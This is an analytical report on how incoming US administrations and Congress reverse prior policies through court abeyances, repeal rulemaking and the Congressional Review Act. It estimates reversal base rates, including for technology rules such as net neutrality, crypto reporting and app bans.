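The new administration can ask the court for an abeyance, which pauses a lawsuit against a rule while the agency reconsiders the rule. This prevents a ruling upholding the rule, which would make repeal harder to justify. It also means the Justice Department does not have to attack a rule that the agency has not yet changed, something the department traditionally avoids. An abeyance has no fixed length. It does not suspend the rule, so it helps the administration most when a court has already suspended it.

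The Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, shows how an abeyance can keep a rule that is already blocked from taking effect. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2016 until the legal challenge was over. In April 2017, the full D.C. Circuit, which had already heard the case, granted the Trump administration's request to pause it, over the objections of the plan's defenders. The Supreme Court's block therefore stayed in place. The EPA proposed a repeal in October 2017 and published the final version in July 2019, and the plan never took effect.

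Before 2017, administrations asked courts for abeyances, which pause a lawsuit, early in a case, and usually nobody objected. Trump's agencies began asking in cases where both sides had filed all their briefs. Only in the Clean Power Plan case had judges already heard oral argument, but Biden's administration obtained abeyances after oral argument in at least six cases. Davis Noll and Revesz found more than thirty requests by Biden's administration, most of them unopposed.

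Courts can refuse to delay a case, especially when the judges have already done the work or someone objects. Appeals courts turned down at least four of the Biden administration's late requests for delay. In one of these cases, about which waters the Clean Water Act protects, the Tenth Circuit issued its decision the day after it refused to wait.

The fastest way for an administration to get rid of a rule can be to stop defending it in court. In its last weeks, Trump's EPA issued a rule that restricted the agency's use of health studies whose underlying data were not public. Biden's EPA told a court on January 31, 2021 that the rule was unlawful, and the court struck it down the next day, twelve days after the inauguration. The agency got rid of at least three other Trump policies in the same way that spring.

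A new administration can get rid of a rule by dropping its predecessor's appeal if a lower court has already struck the rule down. In November 2020 a district court in Illinois threw out Trump's "public charge" rule, which made it harder for immigrants likely to use public benefits to gain permanent residence. An appeals court kept the rule in force during the appeal. The Biden administration dropped the appeal on March 9, 2021, and within a week it had deleted the rule from the regulations without public comment, saying it was only carrying out the court's decision. One appeals judge complained that the administration had bypassed the repeal procedure.

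Both methods generally depend on nobody else defending the rule. If a state or an advocacy group has already joined the case on the rule's side, it can oppose the government's request and keep defending the rule. Those that wait until the government changes sides may be too late. In 2018, courts refused to let states defend an Obama rule on investment advice when the Trump administration declined to appeal a decision against it. In 2021, courts refused to let other states defend the public charge rule.

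### Repeal through a new rulemaking

An agency must use the full rulemaking procedure to repeal a rule that is in force, unless a lawsuit allows a quicker route. Repealing the Clean Power Plan took 21 months from proposal to final text, and nearly 30 from President Trump's inauguration. Davis Noll and Revesz estimate that the lawsuit that normally follows a repeal takes up to two years. Each repeal also takes up staff needed for other rules, which limits how many repeals the agency can attempt at once.

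A repeal is hardest to defend when the agency's own published analysis showed that the rule's benefits well exceeded its costs. Unless something has changed, that analysis implies that repeal would make the public worse off, and courts do not let the agency ignore it. The agency can argue instead that the statute never allowed the rule. But judges now decide that question for themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

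An administration may need nearly a full term to remove a rule, as Trump's did with the Interior Department's 2016 limits on the release of natural gas from oil and gas wells on public land. After Congress failed to cancel the rule, the department postponed its compliance dates, but a California court struck down the postponement in 2017. The department then repealed most of the rule, and the same court struck down the repeal in 2020. When the original rule came before a Wyoming court that year, the government argued that its own rule was unlawful. The judge agreed and struck it down, over the objections of several states and environmental groups.

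Delays are much easier to count than final repeals. Febrizio and Liu could not tell from their data how many of the delayed rules eventually changed. The limited evidence suggests that most midnight rules survive. A 2012 study by Beermann for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how agencies work, found that many midnight rules were routine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Midnight Rulemaking*. Beermann saw no strong sign that midnight rules were worse than others and thought new administrations could cope with the few that were.

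In 2017, Trump's agencies delayed 33 of the 470 economically significant rules from Obama's last year, and Congress cancelled 14 recent rules of all sizes. Together they delayed or cancelled at most 47 of the 470 rules, or roughly 10%, in Trump's first year. That assumes all 14 cancelled rules were economically significant and none was among the 33 delayed. The share repealed over all four years could be smaller, because some delayed rules eventually took effect, or larger, because agencies can repeal a rule later in the term without first delaying it.

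### How the first Trump administration did in court

Published estimates of how often the first Trump administration won in court range from 5% to 31%, mainly because they cover different dates and kinds of case. *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*, from Brookings, looked only at deregulation, less than two years into the term. Two later estimates use case lists kept by the Institute for Policy Integrity, a liberal-leaning think tank at New York University. Taylor (2020) used the institute's public tracker, while Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, used a larger set of cases that she had assembled as the institute's litigation director. The 31% figure, reported on Notice & Comment, covers only major rules on which a court had issued an opinion.

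| Source | What it covers | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, October 2018 | Challenges to deregulation | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Taylor, December 2020 | Challenges to rule changes of all kinds | 28 of 165 (17%) |
| Davis Noll, to January 20, 2021 | Rules, delays, repeals and guidance from executive agencies | 23% of 278 |
| Notice & Comment | Major rules with at least one court opinion | 31% fully upheld |

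Earlier studies found that agencies win about 70% of such cases, compared with 23% in Davis Noll's study. Part of the gap comes from how she counted. Bloomberg Law notes that her losses include policies that agencies withdrew after someone sued, whereas the older studies looked at court decisions. Her cases also came largely from press coverage, officials' press releases and advocacy groups' lists, which probably overrepresent controversial policies.

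The figures for major rules are a fairer comparison because they use the same method for several presidents. Courts fully upheld 63% of the challenged major rules from the Clinton administration and 31% of those from Trump's first term, with Bush and Obama in between but closer to Clinton. By this measure, Trump's agencies won about half as often as Clinton's, rather than a third as often as the historical norm. E&E News' *Legal snags could foil Trump's climate and air pollution rollbacks* gives the institute's loss rate for the same term as 57%. If both figures come from the same data, the remaining 12% or so were split decisions.

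None of the larger tallies measures how often agencies won when they defended repeals in court. Only 79 of Davis Noll's 278 cases were about deregulation, and the others included new limits on asylum and Medicaid. The 5% win rate from 2018 covers only deregulation, but it is based on 19 cases decided early in the term, when many of the losses were over delays that agencies had imposed without public comment. The true rate for repeals over the whole term was probably higher than 5%, but it seems very unlikely to have come near 70%.

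Davis Noll tested several explanations that the administration's supporters had offered for its losses in court. Appeals did not raise the agencies' win rate much, and agencies did not improve with experience. They won more often before judges appointed by Republican presidents, but still far less than the usual 70% of the time. Agencies most often lost because they had done something their statutes did not allow. Davis Noll and Revesz were not neutral, since they had filed briefs in several of these cases, but there is seldom room for dispute about who won a case.

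### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they judged unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip public comment where they could claim good cause. By the end of July about 31% of all final rules had skipped public comment, according to the count cited earlier. The Commerce Department also used an interim final rule when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

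Skipping public comment saves an agency months, but agencies that did so lost many cases in 2017. The government has appealed the decision against the Justice Department's rule on immigration appeals, and one ruling is not enough to estimate a success rate for repeals made without comment.

Tallies of lawsuits against the second Trump administration mix repeals with deportations, dismissals and funding freezes. *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, reports that the administration lost 26 of 27 district court rulings in May 2025, and between two-thirds and three-quarters before that. *How Pro-Democracy Litigation Against the Lawlessness of the Trump-Vance Administration is Working* (2026), by Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration, counts more than 620 lawsuits in the first year, plus roughly 200 to 300 over immigration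 detention, and reports that the administration was losing far more orders than it won.

The administration's supporters point to the appeals courts, which have reversed or paused rulings against Trump far more often than rulings against Biden, according to Chad Mizelle, a former senior Justice Department official cited by Fox News. Both sides may be right, since a government can lose most cases in the district courts and then win many of them on appeal. A pause, though, is temporary and leaves the final outcome open. If the pattern holds, it would be a change from Trump's first term, when appeals did little for him. In that case, forecasters should give less weight to early district court losses.

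Legal Planet attributes some of the losses to Trump's push for agencies to make riskier legal arguments, partly in the hope of cuts that a later president cannot undo. One such argument is that a statute never authorized a rule. If the Supreme Court agrees, no future administration can bring the rule back without a new law. If the courts disagree, the agency has spent years on a failed repeal and may have no other justification for it.

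Challenges to the Trump administration's rollbacks and funding freezes made up 20% of the climate cases filed in the United States in 2025, up from 13% during Trump's first term, according to a London School of Economics analysis reported in Inside Climate News' *Trump's 'Unprecedented' Regulatory Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Protective Climate Lawsuits*.

Some of the repeals will also depend on the next election. A lawsuit over a rule can last two years, so if an agency finishes a repeal after January 2027, courts may still be reviewing it when the next president takes office in January 2029. A Democratic president could then ask courts to pause those cases, or could stop defending the repeals, as Biden's administration did with Trump's rules in 2021.

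## Repeal by Congress under the Congressional Review Act

Agency repeals are slow and usually end up in court. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a rule in a few weeks without giving reasons, if it acts soon after the agency issues the rule.

### From submission to cancellation

An agency must send a finished rule to the House and Senate before the rule can take effect. Members then have 60 days, not counting recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. Each resolution must cancel one whole rule, according to *A Lookback at the Law* (2024), a guide from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, so Congress cannot use the Act to cancel part of a rule or several rules at once.

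The Act matters most in the Senate, where opponents can normally block a bill unless 60 senators vote to proceed. Under the Act, 30 senators can pull a repeal resolution out of committee after 20 days, nobody can amend it, debate lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority passes it. These rules apply for 60 Senate working days, after which a resolution needs the usual 60 votes to proceed.

If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule is void. The agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it, whereas after an ordinary repeal the next administration can bring the rule back. Courts have not settled how similar a new rule can be to a voided one. A federal appeals court recently read the ban narrowly, according to *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026),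 co-written by the law professor Richard Revesz.

Congress often adjourns before a late rule has had its 60 days. The count then restarts in the new session, as if the rule had arrived on the 15th working day. This applies to rules submitted in the old session's last 60 working days, known as the lookback window. Because the days are counted back from adjournment, nobody knows exactly when the window opens until Congress adjourns. In August 2024, the Congressional Research Service estimated an opening date of August 1, as Revesz (2025) recounts in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. Congress then met on a few more days than planned, and the window opened on August 16.

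The new Congress can review rules issued between its start in early January and the inauguration without using the lookback, because agencies submit them to it directly. One of the three rules that Congress cancelled in 2021 was an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule dated January 14.

### Why one party has to win everything

A president will almost never sign a resolution cancelling his own administration's rule, and Congress seldom has the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In 2023 and 2024 members introduced 208 resolutions, more than in any earlier Congress, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Eleven passed both chambers, some with the votes of moderate Democrats who faced difficult elections, and Biden vetoed all eleven. Obama had vetoed five, and Trump vetoed one in 2020.

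The Act therefore works mainly when a new president's party also controls both chambers. Recent elections have usually produced that result, and Revesz notes that the last president to take office facing a Congress of the other party was George H. W. Bush in 1989, before the Act existed. If the White House changes party in 2029 but the opposing party controls one chamber, the historical rates below will be much too high for forecasting.

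The threat of repeal can occasionally lead an agency to suspend a rule even if no resolution is signed into law. In 1998, while Clinton was president, members of both chambers introduced a resolution against a rule on home health care agencies, and the pressure led the agency that issued the rule to suspend it.

### Forty-two cancellations

George W. Bush signed the first repeal under the Act in 2001, cancelling a Clinton rule on workplace ergonomics. Obama signed none, although his party controlled Congress when he took office in 2009. Trump signed 16 in his first term. Fourteen cancelled rules from late in Obama's presidency, and the other two cancelled Consumer Financial Protection Bureau actions, including a rule issued after Trump's inauguration. Biden signed three in 2021. One cancelled a Trump rule that had loosened emissions standards for oil and gas, so the Act can also restore regulation.

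In 2025 Trump signed 22 Congressional Review Act resolutions, more than had been signed in all earlier years combined. According to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025), that brought the total to 42, and Trump had signed 38 of them.

The count for 2026 is less certain. In April both chambers passed a resolution against a Biden-era mining moratorium in Minnesota. In *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the GW Regulatory Studies Center expected Trump to sign it, which would make the total at least 43. Republicans were still bringing resolutions forward in December, when the Senate's floor list included one against an EPA decision on California's rules for ships at berth, according to Newsroom America.

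### The rate among late rules

The 42 repeals include cancellations of old agency actions, which should be counted separately. Of the rules issued late in a president's term, Congress repealed 14 in 2017, 3 in 2021 and 13 in 2025.

The broadest denominator is every rule agencies issued between the window's opening and the inauguration. *After Midnight* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2024) counted 874 final rules between August 1 and November 19, 2024, or about eight a day. At that pace, the 2025 total would be about 1,260, which is consistent with the estimate of more than 1,000 in *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (Inside Energy & Environment, 2025). The earlier totals in the table below assume the same daily pace, with windows opening on June 13, 2016 (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Final Rules Submitted on or After June 13, 2016*)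 and August 21, 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*).

Most of these rules are routine ones that no member of Congress would spend time on, such as aircraft maintenance directives and fishing limits. A more useful denominator is the number of "significant" rules, which the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews before agencies can issue them. The last column adds up Revesz's monthly totals of completed reviews from the first full month after the window opened until the inauguration.

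| Change of party | Share of all late rules cancelled (estimate) | Share of significant late rules cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 of 1,770 (0.8%) | at most 14 of 238 (6%) |
| 2021 | 3 of 1,220 (0.2%) | at most 3 of 189 (2%) |
| 2025 | 13 of 1,260 (1.0%) | at most 7 of 122 (6%) |

The figures for significant rules are upper limits because some cancelled rules never went to OIRA, which did not review independent agencies' rules in those years. In 2025, six of the 13 cancelled rules never went to OIRA, including those on payment apps and crypto brokers. (The Regulatory Review gives the number as five but lists six.) The denominators are also approximate because a rule can take weeks to get from OIRA to Congress.

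Rules that had already attracted political opposition were at much greater risk. In November 2024, *After Midnight* named four of the costliest late Biden rules as likely targets. Congress cancelled one, a charge on methane emissions, and left the others, which covered pay for preschool teachers, lead water pipes and the minimum age for buying tobacco. By the April deadline in 2021, members had introduced resolutions against six Trump rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and Congress cancelled three. In 2017 they introduced 67 resolutions, and 15 became law that year. These rates of 22% to 50% come from small numbers, and a resolution is already a sign that somebody intends to cancel the rule. Still, they are a better starting point for estimating the risk to a rule under open attack than the 1% for late rules in general.

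High cost does not by itself make a rule a likely target. Only five of the first 20 rules cancelled were "major", meaning they had an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. In 2025 Congress cancelled a rule on motor vehicles in a single national park but did not cancel the lead pipe rule, under which replacing pipes would cost $20 billion to $30 billion.

Five of the 13 rules cancelled in 2025 came out late because advocacy groups had sued to force agencies to issue them and won deadlines inside the window. The groups lost those rules, and the ban on similar rules now limits what the agencies can issue instead. Leaving out rules with court deadlines, The Regulatory Review finds that Congress cancelled two of more than 100 major rules issued in the window.

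Congress cancelled almost the same number of rules in 2017 and 2025, although only about half as many significant rules were eligible in 2025. Senate time may be the limit, because each resolution can take up to ten hours of debate while senators are also confirming a new cabinet. Two cases are too few to establish this, and Democrats used the same opportunity far less in 2009 and 2021. But if Senate time is the limit, a forecaster should expect about a dozen late rules to be cancelled after a Republican sweep, however many are eligible, and then judge whether a particular rule would be among them.

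### The spring 2024 rush

An outgoing administration can protect a rule by getting it to Congress before the lookback window opens. Revesz, who ran OIRA from January 2023 to January 2025, writes that the Biden administration did this with its most important rules. OIRA finished reviewing 81 significant rules in April 2024 and four in May. The previous high for April of a departing president's last year, going back to 2008, was 26. Biden's administration completed 52% of its last-year reviews by the end of April, compared with 17% to 22% for George W. Bush, Obama and Trump.

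Delays in publishing these rules or delivering them to Congress after review could still have made them late. EPA finished a rule on oil and gas emissions in December 2023, but it did not appear in the Federal Register until March. OIRA then worked with agencies to speed up both steps. All 81 April rules were in the Federal Register by May 20 and had reached both chambers by August 2, two weeks before the window opened. In 2016, the Obama administration took until September 6 to deliver 17 rules from that April.

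Congress could not use the fast procedure against any of the 81 rules, which included limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Revesz is describing his own work, but the dates come from public records, and opponents of the rules agreed that the procedure could not reach the most important ones. His claim that Congress cancelled so few late rules because OIRA chose them carefully is harder to test, because a Senate short of time would have left most of them in place anyway.

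The early rules also did well in court at first. During 2024 the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court refused to suspend four important EPA rules, including the power plant limits. The Supreme Court had blocked Obama's version of those limits in 2016. But the D.C. Circuit had not decided the power plant case when Trump took office. In February 2025, at the new administration's request, it paused that case and cases on two other air pollution rules from early 2024. In March EPA announced that it would seek to repeal the core of Biden's regulatory program.

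Revesz estimates that the median rule takes about 14 months to go from publication to a D.C. Circuit decision. An administration that wants its rules through the courts before it leaves office would need to finish them in its third year.

### Cancelling old actions

Nine of the 22 cancellations in 2025 did not involve late rules that agencies had submitted in the normal way. The 60-day deadline starts only when Congress receives a rule. Agencies have never submitted many of their decisions because they did not consider them rules, so the deadline for those decisions has not passed.

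Members of Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether such a decision counts as a rule under the Act. If GAO finds that it does, the Senate's 60 days start from the date of GAO's opinion. Congress first cancelled an action this way in 2018, when it overturned a 2013 action by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

In 2025 Republicans used GAO opinions to cancel six Bureau of Land Management plans, which set out how the public may use particular areas of federal land. Jones and Revesz (2026) report in *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* that the oldest dated from April 2022. Senator Kevin Cramer, who requested the opinion on the North Dakota plan, defends the method in a law journal essay, *The Congressional Review Act*. He argues that the plan ignored the state's objections and Congress's instruction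 to keep public land open to many uses, and that the Act exists to check agencies that do this. Thirty-one legal scholars objected that land plans had never counted as rules. The Regulatory Review warns that if they do count, every plan that agencies failed to submit to Congress since 1996 is open to doubt, along with oil and gas leases that depend on those plans.

Congress made the other three cancellations against GAO's advice. Trump's EPA submitted to Congress three Biden-era waivers that had let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal government's. GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, both concluded that the waivers were not rules under the Act. The Senate voted in May 2025 to treat them as rules anyway, and Trump signed the resolutions cancelling them in June. California has sued.

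The Minnesota mining case of 2026 applied the Act to another kind of decision, a public land order that Biden's Interior Department had used more than three years earlier to stop new mining in part of the Superior National Forest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center presents the case as one in which a GAO opinion reopened an old action, but *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) suggests a less straightforward sequence. In February Representative Jared Huffman, a Democrat, complained that Republicans were going ahead before GAO had ruled. Representative Pete Stauber, the resolution's sponsor, replied that they needed no ruling because the Biden administration had failed to send the order to Congress. Brugger also reports that Trump's agencies have been submitting Biden-era decisions themselves so that Congress can cancel them. Either a GAO opinion or a cooperative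 administration can therefore reopen an old action.

A base rate for these cancellations can't be calculated because nobody knows how many unsubmitted actions exist. Even when agencies do submit rules, they are often unsure when Congress has "received" them, because the Act does not define the term. GAO recommended in April 2026 that Congress define it. An agency that wants to protect guidance or a land order can submit it promptly, so that the 60 days run out while a president who supports it can still veto a repeal.

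New cancellations are unlikely from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and Trump keeps the veto. Democrats could still use the Act's fast-track procedure to make him veto resolutions against his own rules, as Republicans did to Biden. If a Democrat wins the White House in 2028 and the party holds both chambers, Congress could use the Act in the usual way to cancel rules issued late in Trump's term. It could also follow the precedents of 2025 and target any action from his term that agencies never submitted to Congress.

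## Internet, telecoms, app and crypto rules across changes of party

The rates so far cover all federal policy, little of which concerns technology. A forecaster estimating how long a technology policy will last can narrow the reference class to technology policies that have already been through a change of party. Net neutrality has the longest record, because the parties have fought over it under four administrations.

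### Net neutrality, 2015 to 2025

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, without blocking websites or slowing them down. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and cable companies, but its power over broadband depends on how the service is classified under the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service" much as it regulates telephone companies, but it has little power over an "information service". Since 2015 the FCC has moved broadband between these categories three times, while Congress has left the definitions unchanged.

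In February 2015, under Obama, the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015) classified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking and discrimination. Both Republican commissioners, Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, dissented. The D.C. Circuit had struck down an earlier attempt to impose net neutrality without reclassifying broadband. Providers asked the same court to suspend the new rules, but it refused the day before they took effect, according to Kelley Drye's *Open Internet Rules Become Effective Today, June 12* (2015).

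Trump made Pai chairman of the FCC in 2017, and on December 14 of that year the agency repealed its net neutrality rules and again classified broadband as an information service. The repeal took effect on June 11, 2018 (FCC, *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date of Restoring Internet Freedom Order*, 2018).

The D.C. Circuit upheld both the FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules and their repeal. It could do so because courts then deferred to agencies on unclear statutes, under a 1984 precedent called Chevron. The Supreme Court had called the relevant statute unclear in 2005, when it upheld an earlier FCC decision on cable internet. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes those two precedents as the legal foundation for the FCC's changes of position.

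Biden signed an order in 2021 calling on the FCC to restore net neutrality, but the agency did not adopt new rules until April 25, 2024, 39 months after his inauguration. Brownstein's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality* explains that supporters lacked the votes until the Senate confirmed Anna Gomez to an empty commission seat in September 2023. The power to dismiss commissioners, which presidents gained in 2026, would not have filled that seat any sooner.

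The rules would probably have had a better chance in court without the delay. Two months after the FCC acted, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, but said that earlier rulings upholding specific agency actions would stand. If the FCC had restored the rules in 2021 and the D.C. Circuit had upheld them again, that ruling might have protected them until a later FCC repealed them.

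The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati, suspended the FCC's net neutrality rules before they took effect. On January 2, 2025, eighteen days before Trump's inauguration, a three-judge panel struck them down in *In re MCP No. 185*. The judges held that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the statute, and wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations".

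Federal net neutrality rules of the 2015 kind were therefore in force for only three years, from June 2015 to June 2018. However, the Code of Federal Regulations contained the 2024 text until August 8, 2025, when the FCC deleted it through *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet; Restoring Internet Freedom* (2025). The same document deleted several telephone competition rules that a court had struck down about 25 years earlier. A measure of survival based on the text of the code would have wrongly counted all of these rules as in force.

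Lawyers disagree about whether the litigation over net neutrality rules is finished. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) suggests that the ruling may have ended it. Four public-interest groups that had defended the rules let the deadline to appeal to the Supreme Court pass. In Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025), they blame the court's current majority for that decision, and a lawyer for one group expects to raise the question in a future case because two other appeals courts have read the law differently. A Democratic FCC could try to restore the rules after 2028, but it would need either a new statute or another court to disagree with the Sixth Circuit.

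California, Washington and New York have kept net neutrality by adopting their own requirements. The Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC probably cannot override them, because appeals courts have held that an agency cannot block state rules in a field where it has no authority. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that California has told the federal government it will accept $1.8 billion in broadband money but does not believe it has to stop enforcing its net neutrality law.

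### Other technology policies since 2017

The FCC's broadband privacy rule was reversed much faster than net neutrality. In October 2016 the agency required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing histories. The rule came late enough for Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump signed the resolution on April 3, 2017. The Act still bars the FCC from issuing a similar rule.

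In August 2020 Trump signed orders against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, and in January 2021 he signed a third against eight other Chinese apps. Federal judges had blocked the TikTok and WeChat bans before they took effect. Biden revoked all three orders on June 9, 2021, but Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Rescinds TikTok and WeChat Prohibitions* (2021) points out that he kept their security aim.

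Biden also kept Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, the legal basis for all three bans. Trump had used it to declare a national emergency over foreign adversaries' access to American communications technology and to let the Commerce Department block risky transactions. Biden's replacement order (Federal Register, 2021) told Commerce to use the same authority to judge foreign apps by criteria such as who controls them and how sensitive their data is. His *Executive Order 14117* (White House, 2024) widened the emergency to cover bulk sales of Americans' personal data. Trump extended the emergency for another year in the *Notice of May 11, 2026* (White House, 2026).

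Crypto policy changed quickly in 2025. In March 2022, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, which told companies holding customers' crypto assets to record a matching liability on their balance sheets. Orrick's *SEC rescinds SAB No. 121 regarding its cryptoasset interpretive guidance* (2025) describes how Congress passed a resolution to cancel the bulletin in 2024 and Biden vetoed it. Opponents of the bulletin failed to override the veto. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletins* shows that the staff rescinded it with a new bulletin on January 23, 2025, three days after the inauguration.

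Congress then cancelled two financial technology rules from Biden's last weeks. One was the Treasury's crypto-broker rule, issued on December 30, 2024. It required some companies that run trading interfaces but don't hold customers' assets to report sales to the tax authorities, according to KPMG's *President Trump signs into law joint resolution overturning digital asset information reporting* (2025). Plural's *HJRES 25* (2025) records a Senate vote of 70 to 28 to cancel the rule, and Trump signed the resolution on April 10, 2025.

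The other rule let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervise the largest payment apps. It covered nonbank companies that handled at least 50 million transactions a year and were not small businesses (Congress Docket, 2025). The House voted 219 to 211 to cancel it (The Lobby, *S.J.Res. 28*, 2025), and Trump signed the resolution on May 9.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing, was still intact on the first anniversary of Trump's second inauguration, according to The Washington Times, although he had urged Congress in March 2025 to get rid of it. However, in August 2025 his administration changed the terms of some of the funding by turning grants promised to the chipmaker Intel into a government stake of about 10% in the company.

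Trump kept parts of Biden's Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity, which Biden had signed four days before leaving office. Trump left it off his first-day list of revocations and amended it on June 6, 2025. The White House announced that he was removing "problematic elements", but the amending order is titled *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*. It deleted several sections, rewrote the one on AI, and retained work on internet routing and on encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

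The table counts time from the inauguration to the new administration's final decision, or to the president's signature on a resolution of Congress.

| Policy | Instrument | Change of party | Outcome | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality rules, 2015 | Agency rule | 2017 | Revoked by the FCC | 328 days |
| Broadband privacy, 2016 | Agency rule | 2017 | Revoked by Congress | 73 days |
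| Net neutrality repeal, 2017 | Agency rule | 2021 | Revoked by the FCC, but a court struck down the revocation | 39 months |
| TikTok, WeChat and other app bans, 2020–21 | Three executive orders | 2021 | Revoked | 140 days |
| Supply-chain security, 2019 | Executive order | 2021 | Kept | None |
| Crypto accounting bulletin, 2022 | Guidance | 2025 | Revoked by SEC staff | 3 days |
| Crypto brokers, 2024 | Agency rule | 2025 | Revoked by Congress | 80 days |
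| Payment apps, 2024 | Agency rule | 2025 | Revoked by Congress | 109 days |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | Statute | 2025 | Kept | None |
| Cybersecurity order, 2025 | Executive order | 2025 | Amended after 137 days | None |
| Net neutrality rules, 2024 | Agency rule | 2025 | Struck down by a court | 18 days before the inauguration |

### The rate among the famous cases

The table includes the 2024 net neutrality rules, but the reversal rate excludes them because a court struck them down before the new administration could act. Of the other ten policies, the new administration or Congress formally reversed six (60%) within a year of the inauguration. The 95% interval is 31% to 83%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

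The first-year reversal rate is the fairest measure because the five policies from 2025 have had less than two years to be reversed. It also leaves out the FCC's 2024 reversal of the 2017 repeal, which was formally adopted, although the repeal continued to govern broadband. Counting that reversal brings the total to seven of ten, or 70%, with an interval of 40% to 89%.

Other choices change the 60% rate a little. The three app orders are counted as one case because Biden revoked them in a single decision. Counting them separately would make the rate eight of twelve, or 67%. If reversals were dated by when they took effect, the 2017 net neutrality repeal would miss the one-year deadline and the rate would fall to five of ten, or 50%.

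This reversal rate is far above most of the general rates, especially for agency rules. New administrations or Congress reversed four of the five agency rules in their first year, whereas Trump's agencies and Congress delayed or cancelled at most about 10% of the economically significant rules from Obama's last year. Congress cancelled at most 6% of significant late rules in 2017 and again in 2025. Executive orders are harder to compare because the table has only three, one of which was reversed, and the general first-year rate varied widely, from 4% in 2017 to between 17% and 28% in 2021 and 64% in 2025.

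Even the lower end of the 31% to 83% interval is about three times the rate for rules. But the interval accounts only for chance, and it would be valid only if the ten policies were independent and picked at random from all technology policy. Two of the ten are from the same fight over net neutrality, and all ten were included because people remember them.

### Technology policies nobody fought over

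Policies tend to become famous because the parties fight over them, and those are the policies a new president wants to reverse. A list drawn from memory or news coverage will therefore overstate how often technology policies are reversed. One way to test for this bias is to check what happened to technology policies that attracted little attention.

At least six such policies survived their first change of party. One requires internet providers to publish accurate information about their speeds, prices and network management. The FCC kept a version of this requirement when it repealed the other 2015 net neutrality rules, and it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations after the deletions of August 2025.

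Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed in April 2015 to freeze the assets of people behind serious cyberattacks, has lasted through three changes of party. Obama, Trump and Biden each amended it. Trump issued one of the amendments, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, and Biden left it in force. In 2025 Trump amended the 2015 order again to cover only foreign persons. He renewed the emergency on which it rests in March 2026, according to Govly's *Continuation of National Emergency for Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

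Three of Biden's policies also survived in 2025. Trump's June order on cybersecurity relies on Biden's 2022 memorandum about preparing federal systems for quantum computers. It also left in place the parts of Biden's 2021 order that push agencies towards cloud services and stricter checks on network users, MeriTalk reported. Trump also told agencies to start work on requiring internet-connected devices sold to the government from January 2027 to carry the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label the FCC created in 2024.

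Adding these six policies lowers the first-year rate from 60% to 38% (six of 16), with an interval of 18% to 61%. The new figure is not a good estimate of the overall rate either, because the quiet list is also biased. Most of its policies are easy to find because Trump's cybersecurity order or the FCC's 2025 cleanup mentions them as still in force, so the list would probably miss an obscure technical rule that an agency quietly withdrew in 2021.

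The reversal rate depends heavily on which cases are included. Adding six cut it by more than a third, and the government has issued hundreds of technology policies. If one in ten is as contested as those in the table, and new administrations reverse 60% of the contested ones and 5% of the rest in their first year, the overall rate would be 10.5%. The one-in-ten and 5% figures are guesses, but the result is close to the general rates for rules, so technology policy as a whole may be no more likely to be reversed than other policy. A proper estimate would need a random sample of technology documents from the Federal Register, drawn before each election and followed for the same length of time.

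For a policy that is already controversial, the 60% remains a reasonable starting point. It is hard to decide what counts as controversial before the outcome is known, but technology rules have a fairly good public record. All the other party's commissioners had dissented from the 2015 net neutrality rules, the 2016 privacy rule and the 2017 repeal, and Congress had voted to cancel the SEC's crypto bulletin. New administrations or Congress reversed all four, three within a year. Pai dissented in 2015 and led the repeal in 2017.

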